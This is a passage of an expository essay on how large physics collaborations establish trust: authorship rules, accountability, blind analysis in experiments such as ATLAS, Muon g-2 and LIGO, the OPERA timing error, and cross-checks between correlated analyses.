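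The panel for the muon spectrometer, the outermost part of ATLAS, worked differently. It listened to presentations without much questioning and hardly explained its December 1993 recommendation. The losing groups revolted, and the panel turned out to have overlooked problems with production and installation. The collaboration rejected the recommendation, and a few months later the muon groups agreed on a new design that used features of all three competing technologies.

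Tuertscher and colleagues used this contrast as a natural experiment. They used words such as "because" and "therefore" in each community's technical notes to measure how much it justified its choices, and they also measured how far its members' expertise overlapped. The muon community scored lower on both at first but later largely caught up. Unexpected technical problems delayed 14% of the muon community's design tasks, by 6.7 months on average, and 9% of the calorimeter community's, by 2.7 months on average.

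These figures fit the idea that open argument prevents trouble, but the researchers acknowledge that the comparison can't establish cause. It covers only two communities, and the muon spectrometer may have been harder to design. The data on delays also begin in 1997, when the muon community was already justifying its choices about as much as the calorimeter community, so the problems would have to have appeared years after the lack of argument that caused them. The episodes at the panels are more convincing because they show particular people finding particular faults in work outside their own specialty.

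All this evidence comes from building a detector, where groups competed for a place in the design and had a strong motive to find each other's mistakes. An analyst who receives a calibration from another group has less reason to look for mistakes in it. CORDIS's *Arriving at new knowledge* describes a European project that aims to trace such exchanges through ATLAS's emails and internal web pages, to study how the collaboration generates and validates knowledge. The project turned to these records because most earlier studies relied on published papers, selected interviews and observation.

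## Membership, authorship and reputation as grounds for trust

An analyst who uses another group's calibration usually can't redo it, but knows something about the people who made it. They belong to the same collaboration, they have done enough work to qualify for authorship on its papers, and they have a reputation among their colleagues. A reader outside the collaboration sees only the author list.

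### How a name gets on the list

At ATLAS, a newcomer becomes an author by completing a task that benefits the whole experiment. The task is always technical or service work, according to the collaboration's answers to the European working group on recognition (*JENAS*, 2020). Argonne National Laboratory's *Potential projects for ATLAS authorship qualification* includes software for validating jets and signal processing for a calorimeter among the possible tasks, and a project leader has to approve the details of each one. ATLAS has since changed its qualification policy, and developers rebuilt the software that tracks candidates so that it could handle the new rules and any later changes (*ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy*).

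*The CMS Constitution* (CMS Collaboration, 2015) allows physicists, engineers and doctoral students to sign papers after a year of membership if they spend a significant part of their working time on CMS and their institute has met its obligations for them. The current rules, on CMS Collaboration's *Paper Tool Management Website*, also require six months of service, such as shifts and technical work, or four months for people who registered after July 1, 2025. Someone must also have paid a share of the running costs for each physicist or engineer, but not for students. Anyone who meets these conditions becomes an author automatically, unless the leader of their institute's team objects.

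CMS authors keep signing papers for a year after they leave. Under the 2015 constitution, people who retire or leave the field get four more months for every year they belonged before 2010, up to four extra years. CMS treats 2010 as the year its first physics paper appeared. Someone who joined in 1998 and retired in 2015 could therefore still have been signing in 2020. This rewards people who spent years building a detector before there was anything to publish.

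The LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2018) asked members to devote at least half of their research effort to LIGO for about a year. It updated its author list every six months, so newcomers waited 8 to 14 months to be added, and people who left stayed on the list for 12 to 18 months. The list also included engineers and technicians who had made important contributions to the detectors.

CDF, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, used a standard author list before the LHC started. Kathryn Grim reported in *Symmetry* magazine that almost every CDF paper named all 602 members in alphabetical order. From April 2007, physicists therefore cited CDF's work as "T. Aaltonen et al.", after a Finnish PhD student.

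Whether an author stays on the list depends partly on what their institute does. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2023) expected each group to spend at least seven hours a week per counted member on infrastructure and operations. Undergraduates, students who were not authors, administrative staff and emeritus members were not counted. A group with ten counted members was therefore expected to contribute at least 70 hours a week, nearly two full-time jobs. LIGO reissues these policies from time to time, most recently in September 2026.

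A 2023 policy text for sPHENIX, a detector at Brookhaven National Laboratory, penalizes institutes that neglect such duties. An institute that does less than 75% of its shifts in two consecutive annual runs loses authors in proportion. For example, if it has done 60% of its shifts and asks for 20 author places, it gets 12. It cannot remove students or postdocs who have done their own shifts. The collaboration can also remove an author for misconduct, by a majority of all possible votes on the board of institutes.

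When institutes share out the duties, one person's service can earn someone else a place on the author list. Jeremy Birnholtz, who studies how scientists collaborate, interviewed 32 people from ATLAS and CMS at CERN in the summer of 2004. Many senior physicists said they were spending the last part of their careers on ATLAS so that younger colleagues from their institutes could join when the data arrived. CMS now has a stricter rule, which requires new authors to do the months of service themselves. Even so, a name on the list shows only that a person did some useful work and that their institute supported them.

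### What medical editors ask of an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has four authorship criteria, and an author must meet all of them. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* adds further expectations, some specifically for large groups.

| ICMJE clause | Can an ordinary collaboration member meet it? |
|---|---|
| Substantial contribution to the design, data, analysis or interpretation | Usually, if building and running the detector counts as acquiring data |
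| Drafting the paper or reviewing it critically | Has the opportunity, but often doesn't take it |
| Final approval of the published version | Tacitly, by not withdrawing |
| Accountability for getting questions about any part investigated and resolved | Yes, by taking the question to the right people |
| Ability to identify who is responsible for other parts | Mostly, with the help of internal records |
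| Confidence in the integrity of coauthors | Yes, though mostly without knowing them |
| In large groups, full confidence in the accuracy of other authors' work | Only on trust |

ICMJE's first criterion covers most of a collaboration, because acquiring data requires a working detector. But ICMJE means a contribution to the work in the paper, and membership rules don't tie people to particular papers. Some projects on Argonne's list are for a new inner tracker and electronics that ATLAS will use only after the LHC upgrade. Someone could therefore qualify as an author of a paper by working on equipment that had no part in producing its results.

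Members have more trouble meeting the second and third criteria. Grim noted that some CDF authors might not have read the papers, because they were busy with other parts of the experiment. CMS circulates every draft, but there are too many for most signatories to review critically. An author's name stays on a paper unless they tell the chair of the authorship committee that they don't want to sign it. CMS also extends the year of continued signing to members who have died, although they cannot approve the papers. This makes sense if a signature is a record of past work, but ICMJE also wants it to mean responsibility for the finished paper.

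The fourth criterion makes each author accountable for "all aspects of the work" by requiring them to ensure that questions about its accuracy or integrity are "appropriately investigated and resolved." A tracker specialist can do this for the photon calibration by finding the people responsible and insisting on an answer. If the criterion required each author to explain and defend every part personally, no collaboration member could meet it, and neither could a surgeon who leaves the statistics of a trial to a colleague.

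ICMJE's clause about full confidence in other people's accuracy is harder to defend. Small chances of error add up over a long chain of work, so members can't reasonably have full confidence in every part. It is more reasonable for them to be confident that someone would have caught a serious mistake.

Physicists have a looser standard. The American Physical Society (APS) says that everyone who makes a meaningful contribution should have the opportunity to be an author. Some editors also doubt that one definition can serve every field. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* mentions growing concern about this and calls the ICMJE criteria "not always practical."

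### Credit without a first author

Alphabetical author lists make it nearly impossible for outsiders to tell who did what. Thelwall (2019), in *Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research*, used a database of journal articles to identify 3,927 groups that had published at least three papers with largely the same 20 or more authors. The 19 largest groups, led by ATLAS with 755 papers, all listed authors mostly alphabetically. Thelwall concluded that research evaluators cannot identify individual contributions in huge physics and astronomy collaborations that list authors this way.

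Citation counts don't help in judging individual members of a large collaboration. *A Thousand Invisible Cords Binding Astronomy and High-Energy Physics* (2007) cites a technical paper from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which maps galaxies and stars. The paper had 144 authors and 1,356 citations, so an evaluator could credit each author with all 1,356 or with an equal share of 9.4. The essay recommends asking people inside and outside the collaboration instead. But *Fractional Authorship in Nuclear Physics* (2015) reports that a major American university delayed the promotion of a professor of high-energy physics for lack of first-author papers.

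Physicists have proposed several remedies. A working group with members from ATLAS, CMS and other experiments suggested that collaborations could publish a web page for each paper showing who contributed what, keep public records of members' talks and positions, and mark the principal authors in the author list (Herten 2008, *Report from the IUPAP Commission on Particles and Fields (C11)*). A proposal in *CERN Courier* would have let the people who did a piece of work publish it as a note under their own names, after a review that included outsiders.

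ATLAS has adopted some of this internally, but it refuses to stop listing authors alphabetically. It regards all members as "equal shareholders of the data," because a result depends on detector construction, calibration and computing as much as on the final analysis. In 2019 it asked a group of members whether individuals should be able to publish technical papers based on its internal simulations. After four months the group advised against it, partly because members might neglect slow calibration work for projects that earned them a paper, and partly because they might quarrel over who belonged on the author list. ATLAS also warned that it could lose hardware and software experts in the long run if papers named only the people who performed the analysis. These are predictions, but the concern is reasonable because poor calibration makes a result unreliable.

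Inside ATLAS, people can find out much more about a colleague. The internal notes behind each paper describe what members of the analysis team did, and a database lists the positions each person has held. A committee ranks candidates for conference talks by their contributions, by nominations from project leaders and others, and by the time since their last talk. Members who haven't done a minimum of technical work in the previous three years can't be given a talk. Awards for outstanding achievement go only to work outside physics analysis.

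Senior colleagues pass some of this information to universities in letters of recommendation, but employers outside universities sometimes don't ask for letters. ATLAS admitted that an outside referee still can't easily tell what a convener's job involves. Birnholtz concluded from his interviews that formal credit was of little use for hiring and promotion, so evaluators had to rely on informal reputation. His interviewees also disagreed about who deserved to be on the author list. One wondered about a physicist who belonged to a group but had never set foot in the experiment. Birnholtz found the 32 interviewees partly through one another's recommendations, so the interviews can't establish how common each opinion was in the two collaborations.

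Surveys have also found dissatisfaction. After a survey by the European Committee for Future Accelerators, ATLAS spent a year reviewing how it allocated conference talks, and in September 2020 it began letting members volunteer for them. Another survey, by the board representing ATLAS's early-career scientists, found respondents reasonably satisfied with the openness of elections but less satisfied with appointments made by individual leaders, such as those of subgroup conveners. ATLAS gives no sample sizes for either survey, so it is unclear how widespread the dissatisfaction is.

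Reputation matters more because leaders have little formal power. Nautilus' *Who Really Found the Higgs Boson* (2014), by an engineer who works with ATLAS, describes a project leader employed in California whose project engineer worked for an institute in Italy. The leader couldn't promote, discipline or formally review the engineer, and had to rely on discussion and compromise. It also reports that members are suspicious of anyone who seems to take too much personal credit in the media.

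This kind of reputation is better evidence than a signature for someone deciding whether to rely on a colleague's calibration. A physicist who has watched the colleague answer difficult questions in meetings for three years has learned something about their competence and candor. But the ranking for talks measures how much people contribute and how highly others rate them, not how often their work turned out to be right. It can also miss good work. ATLAS gives the example of two teams that develop different ways of doing the same job. The collaboration uses one, and the other team is left without a finished product.

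### Who answers for the whole

*Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla 2014) argues that very large collaborations face a crisis of accountability. Scientists constantly make choices about method that the evidence doesn't settle. Many of these choices reduce the risk of one kind of error by increasing the risk of another, so they depend on which error the scientist considers worse. In a large collaboration, many people make such choices separately, and others may be unable to reconstruct them later. There may then be nobody who can justify their combined effect.

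Suppose an experiment finds 50 more events than expected, with a statistical uncertainty of 8 events and a systematic uncertainty of 5. The total uncertainty is √(8² + 5²) = 9.4, so the excess is 5.3 sigma and the team can claim a discovery. The systematic uncertainty combines independent estimates from many specialists. If each specialist had added 40% to be safe, the systematic uncertainty would be 7, the total 10.6 and the excess only 4.7 sigma. Nobody would have decided that the experiment as a whole should be so cautious, even though each specialist could defend the extra 40%.

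One reply is that the collaboration answers for the result through its procedures. If LIGO's observational papers list a corresponding author, it is "LSC spokesperson," with no personal name, so the duty to respond passes to whoever holds the office. At CMS, the publications committee settles conflicts between authors and reviewers. In extraordinary cases, the spokesperson and the chair of the collaboration board can tell a journal that CMS does not endorse a paper. Such procedures give critics someone to address and let the collaboration correct or disown a result.

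This works well for a mistake in one part, because the spokesperson can send the question to the group responsible. It works less well for the combined effect of many defensible choices, unless the collaboration also makes somebody responsible for reviewing them together. Berkeley Lab wants large groups to identify the individuals who accept direct responsibility for the research, but that would help here only if one of them were responsible for this combined review.

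Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla argue that collaborations need social models to be accountable, meaning accounts of how the work is divided and how the participants' interests and values affect their methods. ATLAS's internal notes provide part of such a model. Interests are harder to document, and they matter more in a drug trial, where some contributors may profit from a positive result, than in a measurement of the Higgs mass.

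Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright (2021) question whether authors have to stand behind their conclusions. In *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors*, they argue that the main conclusions of scientific papers don't have to follow any of the rules philosophers have proposed for ordinary assertions, such as that people should assert only what is true, what they believe, or what they have good reason to believe. This does not excuse misreporting data. Their historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, whose work in the early twentieth century broke these rules but still succeeded. They also argue that science makes progress as a collective inquiry, which benefits when people put forward ideas for others to test before the evidence favors those ideas.

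On this view, a collaboration member who privately doubts a result does nothing wrong by signing the paper. That seems right when a paper has thousands of authors, most of whom can't judge the evidence. The view also holds that the conclusion need not be justified, which is harder to accept for a measurement. Other physicists can test a speculative theory before they rely on it, but they use a published particle mass directly in their own calculations, as CMS does when it calibrates photon energies with the mass of the Z boson. They need the collaboration to have good evidence for the number, even if many authors don't.

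They would also benefit from hearing about serious doubts, but author lists are a poor way to find out about them. LIGO's 2018 policy lets members take their names off a paper, but the collaboration doesn't treat a removal as disagreement unless the member explicitly gives that reason.

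## Hiding the answer until the analysis is fixed

Members of a collaboration are more likely to doubt a number that looks wrong than one that looks right, and this habit can bias the result. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 12 and earlier experiments reported 10. A new experiment has two undetected errors, one that raises its reading by 3 and one that lowers it by 2, so it first gives 13. The team looks for a mistake, corrects the first error and gets 10. This agrees with the earlier work, so they stop looking and publish. Their correction was right, but they would have reached 12 if they had also found and corrected the second error.

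Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common experimenter's bias in their field. Blind analysis prevents it by fixing the method before anyone sees the answer. In the early 1930s the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass with an apparatus that needed an angle of about 340 degrees. He asked the machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees but not exactly that, and learned its true value only after finishing the rest of the analysis.

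Bias can also enter when analysts choose their cuts, the rules for which events to keep. Klein and Roodman give an example with 2,500 background events and ten cuts that should each keep 90% of them, leaving about 872. If the analysts can see the result and choose cuts that each keep 1% too many events where they hope for a signal, about 963 remain. The excess of 91 is about three times the expected fluctuation of √872, or 30, so it looks like a three-sigma signal. Klein and Roodman concede that a bias of 1% in every cut is hard to reach in practice.

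### Evidence from past measurements

Nobody can observe an unconscious preference directly, so the evidence for it comes from the history of measurements. Four measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s were about 17 km/s below later values. The physicist R. T. Birge, reviewing them in 1957, suggested that an investigator searches for errors until the result is close to the accepted one, and then stops.

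Klein and Roodman took past measurements of four other quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, and compared each with the average already published at the time and with the 2004 average. They used chi-squared, which adds up the squared distances from a reference value, with each distance in units of the expected uncertainty. The total was 131.2 against the earlier averages, where chance would give about 83, and 249.7 against the 2004 averages, where chance would give about 82.

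The measurements were therefore closer to what physicists believed at the time than to what they believe now. But their scatter around the earlier averages, 131.2, was still more than chance predicts. Experiments that share a technique can also share its errors, which would produce the same pattern even if the experimenters were unbiased. Klein and Roodman acknowledge this, and that they selected the data themselves.

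Measurements of the lifetimes of B mesons, particles that contain a bottom quark, seem to agree too well. Their chi-squared was 4.5, where chance would give about 13. Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, notes that a value this low occurs only 1.5% of the time, though overcautious error bars would have the same effect. Klein and Roodman also cite a fit to solar neutrino data with a chi-squared of 70.2, where chance would give 81, but chance produces a value that low about one time in five. So the historical evidence is only suggestive. A better argument for blinding is that nobody can estimate the size of this bias afterwards and include it in the systematic uncertainty.

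### Ways to hide an answer

In a search for a rare process, physicists usually hide the region where the signal would appear. Around 1990, experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory looked for kaons decaying into a muon and an electron, a decay that physicists did not expect under the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Real decays would have fallen inside a small box on a plot of two measured quantities. The team chose its criteria for selecting events using data outside the box, then looked inside and found nothing. A team should make the hidden box slightly larger than the signal region, so that it can still adjust the signal region's boundary before looking inside. Physicists must know in advance where to put the box, so the method is hard to use in searches for new particles of unknown mass.

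For a precise measurement of one quantity, a team can add a secret number to the answer. The KTeV experiment at Fermilab measured ε′/ε, a small number that describes a difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. Its fitting program displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

where a random-number generator chose both the sign and the constant C. As an invented example in units of 0.0001, suppose that the true value is 20, the sign is negative and C is 37. The screen shows −20 + 37 = 17. The team then finds a correction that raises the true value by 2, and the screen shows 15. They can see how large the correction is, but not whether it moves the result toward the value they expect. C typically varied by about 60 in these units, so the 17 by itself told them almost nothing. When they finally learn the sign and the constant, they recover 37 − 15 = 22. In practice KTeV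 had to reveal the sign early to evaluate its systematic errors fully. It unblinded the result a week before announcing it.

Teams can also tune an analysis on a small part of the data and apply it unchanged to the rest. LIGO used 10% of its data this way in an early search for bursts of gravitational waves, and left that 10% out of the final result. The rest of the data has different random fluctuations, so cuts that happen to suit the fluctuations in the sample give no advantage there. But the sample has to be representative, and the method doesn't prevent stopping bias, because the team can still see roughly what the answer will be.

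If the answer is a count of events, a team can hide the true count by adding fake signals. At the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, researchers measured neutrinos from the Sun by counting the neutrons they released in heavy water. For the second measurement, the team added an unknown number of neutrons from cosmic rays and removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%. If they had only added neutrons, members would have known that the true count was no higher than the one they saw. After undoing both changes, they measured a flux of 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimeter per second, close to the 5.09 million of their first measurement.

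### The ATLAS search for Higgs decays to two W bosons

Blinding was standard at BABAR, a California experiment on B mesons, but not at the LHC when ATLAS took its 2011 data. Mills (2022) describes in *The ATLAS Higgs boson discovery from the WW perspective* how one ATLAS group adopted it. The group was looking for Higgs bosons that decay into two W bosons, each of which decays into a neutrino and an electron or muon. The neutrinos escape, so there is no sharp mass peak, and the Higgs would appear only as an excess over several large backgrounds.

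The 2011 data were ambiguous. At every mass the group tested, background alone had at least a 15% chance of producing an excess as large as the one they saw. When ATLAS combined all the decay channels, it found a 3.5 sigma excess at 126 GeV, but there was a 1.4% chance of such a fluctuation somewhere in the mass range searched. Mills, who hoped that the Standard Model's Higgs boson did not exist, worried that the WW search might keep finding nothing and that nobody would believe that result "in the excitement of the discovery rush."

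Mills proposed hiding the events in which a light Higgs boson would show up. The group hid an event if it met all of these conditions:

- Its transverse mass, a mass calculated only from motion at right angles to the beam, was between 82.5 and 140 GeV.
- The angle between the two leptons, seen along the beam, was less than 1.8 radians (103 degrees).
- The combined mass of the two leptons was less than 50 GeV.
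- It contained no jets, or none that the software identified as coming from a bottom quark.

The limits on transverse mass are 0.75 × 110 GeV and 1.0 × 140 GeV, chosen to cover Higgs masses from 110 to 140 GeV. The angle matters because the Higgs boson has no spin, which makes the two leptons less likely to fly off in opposite directions. In the data that stayed visible, the expected signal had to be less than 2% of the background. The group also kept visible the regions it used to measure the backgrounds.

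At a workshop on the Italian island of Ischia in March 2012, the group planned a simpler analysis that used only events with one electron and one muon. It detailed the plan in a 40-page document for its editorial board to approve. By June the group was meeting daily. On June 26 ATLAS's spokesperson, Fabiola Gianotti, refused to let the group show the result at the coming summer conference, saying that ATLAS could bend its review rules but not break them. The next day the group presented the complete analysis with the signal region still hidden. The chair of the editorial board supported unblinding, and after a heated technical discussion those present agreed. Later that day the group looked at the hidden events and saw an excess in the expected place.

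ATLAS announced its discovery on July 4 without the new WW data and released the WW result on July 18. That result had a significance of 2.8 sigma, compared with the 2.3 sigma expected for a Higgs boson of 125 GeV. With this channel included, ATLAS's overall significance rose from 5.0 sigma on July 4 to 5.9 in the discovery paper.

A 2.8 sigma result is weak on its own, and it supports the other channels only if the group didn't choose its cuts to produce the signal everyone by then expected. Even an outsider who couldn't judge the backgrounds has a reason to believe it didn't, because the group settled the cuts before looking at the new data. This protection was incomplete because the 2.8 sigma also includes the 2011 data, which the group had already seen.

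### Two layers of blinding in Muon g-2

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured how strongly the muon behaves as a magnet. This strength is expressed by a number called g, which is exactly 2 in the simplest theory. The experiment measured the small excess, (g − 2)/2, called the magnetic anomaly. Muons circled in a magnetic ring while their spins turned slightly faster than their direction of travel. The anomaly is proportional to the difference between these two rates (about 229,000 cycles per second) divided by a second frequency, which measures the magnetic field. An earlier version of the experiment, at Brookhaven, had found an anomaly about 2.5 parts per million (ppm) larger than predicted, a possible sign of unknown particles. According to *Muon g-2*, a review of theory and experiment, nobody at Brookhaven could work on both frequencies, so nobody could calculate the anomaly early.

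Fermilab's g-2 experiment hid its result from the analysts by altering the clock that its detectors used to time each particle. The clock should have run at 40 MHz, but two people outside the collaboration set it to a secret frequency (Price, 2025, *Latest results from the g-2 experiment at Fermilab*). For the last three years of data, this was between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. At 39.998 MHz, for example, the clock would run 50 ppm slow, so any frequency calculated on the assumption of 40 MHz would be 50 ppm too high. The analysts knew only the range, which left an uncertainty of 50 ppm, about 20 times the discrepancy they were testing. A second secret clock let them check that the first was stable without learning its frequency (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026, *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*).

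Each of the five analysis teams also added its own software offset, so that it would not drift toward another team's answer. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes the method, which starts with a phrase the team chooses. A program converts the phrase into a random number, mostly within ±24 ppm, that the team never sees. Suppose two teams would get 50.0 and 50.1 ppm above some reference value without offsets, and their offsets are +12 and −7 ppm. They see 62.0 and 43.1, so neither team can tell how close its result is to the other's. If both then switch to a common offset of −15 ppm, they see 35.0 and 35.1 and can investigate the 0.1 ppm disagreement while the true value stays hidden.

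This last stage exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the final average, according to Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*. The teams fixed them, which changed the results by a few parts per billion (ppb). The collaboration could release the clock frequency only by unanimous decision, according to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022). Lusiani (2025), in *Fermilab Muon g-2 final result*, reports that members approved the result before the unblinding on May 20, 2025. Combined with the earlier data, the result gives an anomaly of 0.001165920705 with an uncertainty of 127 ppb. The goal had been an uncertainty of 140 ppb, according to Fermilab's *Muon g-2 announces most precise measurement of the magnetic anomaly*.

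Theorists were revising their prediction at about the same time. CERN Courier's *Fermilab's final word on muon g-2* (2025) gives both versions. The May 2025 prediction is 1.9 ppm higher than the 2020 one, a change 15 times as large as the measurement's uncertainty. The measured anomaly is about 5.7 sigma from the old prediction and 0.6 sigma from the new one. If analysts had kept looking for errors until their result matched the old prediction, it would have been far from the new one.

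### LIGO's planted signals

In September 2010, LIGO and Virgo picked up what looked like a merger of two compact objects, such as black holes or neutron stars. Its possible locations in the sky included the constellation Canis Major, so members of the collaborations called it the Big Dog. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, recounts that they knew a small team, sworn to secrecy, might plant fake signals. The Big Dog was one of these, which the team had created by moving the detectors' mirrors as a real wave would, according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011). After removing it, the analysts had no gravitational waves to report.

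This kind of blinding hides whether a signal is real, so every candidate has to be taken seriously. The analysts estimated that noise would produce an event as convincing as the Big Dog once in 7,000 years. They had searched about 204 days of data, so the chance of a false alarm was about 1 in 12,500, or 3.8 sigma. Nearly everyone was soon convinced that the event was either real or planted, but the collaboration still spent an extreme amount of time analyzing it and writing it up. The collaboration learned that it could take a detection through the whole process. It also learned that the test itself could go wrong, because some puzzles about the source came from slightly outdated software that the secret team had used.

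An earlier planted signal did not appear in the analysts' main list of candidates because it arrived while the ground near the Louisiana detector was shaking, and they had a rule that excluded such periods. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the organizers revealed the details before anyone had checked the excluded data. The collaboration therefore never found out how it would have handled the signal without knowing the answer.

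Planted signals can also mislead people years later. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed LIGO's old data and found what seemed to be a signal from two merging neutron stars, recorded on June 5, 2007. Noise would produce such a signal less than once in a billion years, and no list of planted signals included it. Fong and colleagues found a matching signal in the non-public record of commands sent to LIGO's mirrors. They concluded that someone had planted it as a blind test that nobody documented.

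### What blinding costs

Some physicists object that blinding slows the work down. Klein and Roodman reply that it caused delays in the cases they reviewed only because people checked their work more carefully before unblinding. In most of those cases, a team hid a single number. The Big Dog took far more effort, although much of that was practice for a real detection.

A more serious objection is that a team may miss something obvious in the data it has hidden. The physicist Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman about an experiment that looked for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had put its frequency below about one in a million, so the team concentrated on reducing the background. Then they heard that physicists at CERN had seen it at about one in 10,000. They checked their own data and found a signal they could have seen on the first day. A team can guard against this by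 looking openly at a small sample of its data, which is enough to reveal a large signal but not a subtle one.

Blinding can also make it harder to look for systematic errors, because some checks reveal the answer. The BABAR collaboration measured a difference between matter and antimatter that anyone could see by comparing two curves. At first it disguised the plots and did not let analysts draw the fitted curve over the data, so they looked only at the differences between the fit and the data. Later it found that a plot of the matter and antimatter samples added together was enough to check the fit and did not reveal the asymmetry. Teams can often find such a compromise, but they may have to do some checks after unblinding.

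If one of those checks reveals a mistake, Klein and Roodman say the team should correct it and report what it changed. This is sensible, since nobody should publish a number they know to be wrong. But it reintroduces stopping bias, because a team that dislikes its unblinded answer will look harder for mistakes than one that likes it. Readers can allow for this only if the team says which changes it made after unblinding.

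### A badly connected cable

Blinding does not protect against unsuspected errors in the apparatus. After publishing its first two results, both from blind analyses, the Muon g-2 collaboration discovered that the response of its detectors fell slightly as the rate of incoming particles rose. This shifted the measured frequency by about 40 parts per billion, and the collaboration revised the earlier results.

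OPERA had a much larger error of this kind. The experiment, in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy, timed neutrinos arriving from CERN, 730 km away. In September 2011 it reported that they arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The collaboration had done the analysis blind, but it used a wrong figure for the time a signal took to travel through 8.3 km of optical fiber from a clock on the surface to the detector.

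In 2006 and 2007, the team had correctly measured the delay at about 40,996 nanoseconds. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. The corrected version of Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, traces the difference to an improperly connected optical cable. Less light reached the receiver, so it responded late. This made the detector's clock run late, and neutrinos seemed to arrive early. The team also found that an oscillator ran 0.124 ppm fast, which partly offset the first error. With both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of about 7 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

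More data would not have exposed the fault. Particles from cosmic rays that crossed both OPERA and a neighboring detector showed that the timing had shifted around August 2008 and stayed constant until the repair in December 2011, so the results from 2009, 2010 and 2011 agreed with each other and were all wrong. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, timed seven neutrinos from the same beam and found that their travel time differed from light's by only 0.3 nanoseconds, with uncertainties of 4.9 and 9.0, according to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012). OPERA repeated its own measurement in May 2012 with better timing and found a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds, according to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012).

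OPERA's error came to light partly because the result was so hard to believe that people kept checking the equipment. If another error had cancelled the cable fault and the measured speed had been exactly that of light, the fault might well have gone unnoticed. A blind analysis would have given the expected answer, and nobody would have had much reason to measure the fiber again.

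## Separate teams as a check on each other

A second team with its own equipment can catch a fault like OPERA's badly connected cable, even when the wrong answer looks plausible. Physicists duplicate work at three levels. Several teams can analyze the same data within one experiment, which exposes mistakes in software and fitting but rarely in the detector they all use. Two experiments at one accelerator, such as ATLAS and CMS, can also reveal detector faults. Experiments at different accelerators or with different methods share even less, though they may still rely on the same theory.

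### How shared errors affect agreement

Suppose two teams measure the same quantity, each with uncertainty s. The correlation r between their errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The variance of each result, which is its uncertainty squared, is s². For the two results together:

variance of the average = s²(1 + r)/2

variance of the difference = 2s²(1 − r)

The variance of the sum is s² + s² + 2rs², and the average is half the sum, so its variance is a quarter of that. For the difference, the shared part cancels, so 2rs² is subtracted instead of added. With s = 10, the formulas give:

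| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the average | √50 = 7.1 | √75 = 8.7 |
| Expected size of the difference (one sigma) | √200 = 14.1 | √100 = 10 |
| Chance that the results agree to within 10 | 52% | 68% |

Shared errors make the two results agree more often, but they also make the average less precise. Someone who wrongly assumes that r is 0 will give the agreement too much weight and quote too small an uncertainty.

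In practice people often have to guess r. Fischer, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data*, combined several colliders' measurements of the weak mixing angle, a number that describes how the Z boson interacts with other particles. The main systematic uncertainty comes from parton distribution functions (PDFs), which describe how a proton's momentum is divided among its quarks and gluons. Every experiment that collides protons needs them. The experiments had not published a combination, so Fischer and colleagues assumed PDF correlations of 25% to 75%, depending on how similar the measurements were. They got an uncertainty of 0.00021, compared with 0.00017 if all the errors were independent. The larger figure includes 0.00006, added in quadrature, in case the assumed correlations are wrong.

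### Seven analyses of one frequency

The muons in the Muon g-2 ring decay into positrons, and the number of high-energy positrons reaching the detectors rises and falls at the frequency the experiment measures. Aguillard and colleagues report that five teams produced seven results for this frequency from the last three years of data.

The teams identified positrons in different ways. One method fits the signal in each detector crystal separately and then groups signals that arrive close together. Another simultaneously fits the signals in a three-by-three block around the crystal with the most energy. The teams also described the motion of the muon beam differently, in fits with 7 to 50 adjustable parameters. An eighth analysis used only the total energy over time, so it didn't have to separate positrons that arrived together. The collaboration left it out of the average and used it as a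 cross-check.

All the teams worked on nearly the same positrons, so their results should differ by much less than their uncertainties suggest. In the largest of the four data sets, one team got an uncertainty of 200 ppb when it counted all positrons equally and 180 ppb when it gave more weight to the more informative ones. Independent results with these uncertainties would typically differ by √(200² + 180²) = 269 ppb, but for two methods related in this way, the typical difference is only √(200² − 180²) = 87 ppb. The actual difference was 104 ppb, or about 1.2 sigma, which is unremarkable, but the test was three times as strict as it would have been with independent data. Correlation can therefore help reveal mistakes in an analysis, because the random fluctuations that could hide them largely cancel.

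For other pairs of analyses, the collaboration estimated how far apart the results should typically be. It did this by analyzing 200 artificial versions of each data set, made by randomly redrawing blocks of about ten minutes from the real data. Aguillard and colleagues report that the actual differences were about as large as expected.

The teams also exchanged data that they had processed with different methods, and changed their procedures step by step to match one another's so they could find the source of any differences. In doing so, one team discovered that its fit had been adjusting a reference frequency that should have stayed fixed.

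To combine the seven results, the collaboration took a simple average and assumed that they were fully correlated. With r = 1, the variance of an average is still s², so the extra analyses added no precision and served only as checks. A weighted average might seem better, but it can depend heavily on r. For two results with uncertainties s₁ and s₂, the weight for the second that minimizes the uncertainty is

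(s₁² − r s₁s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

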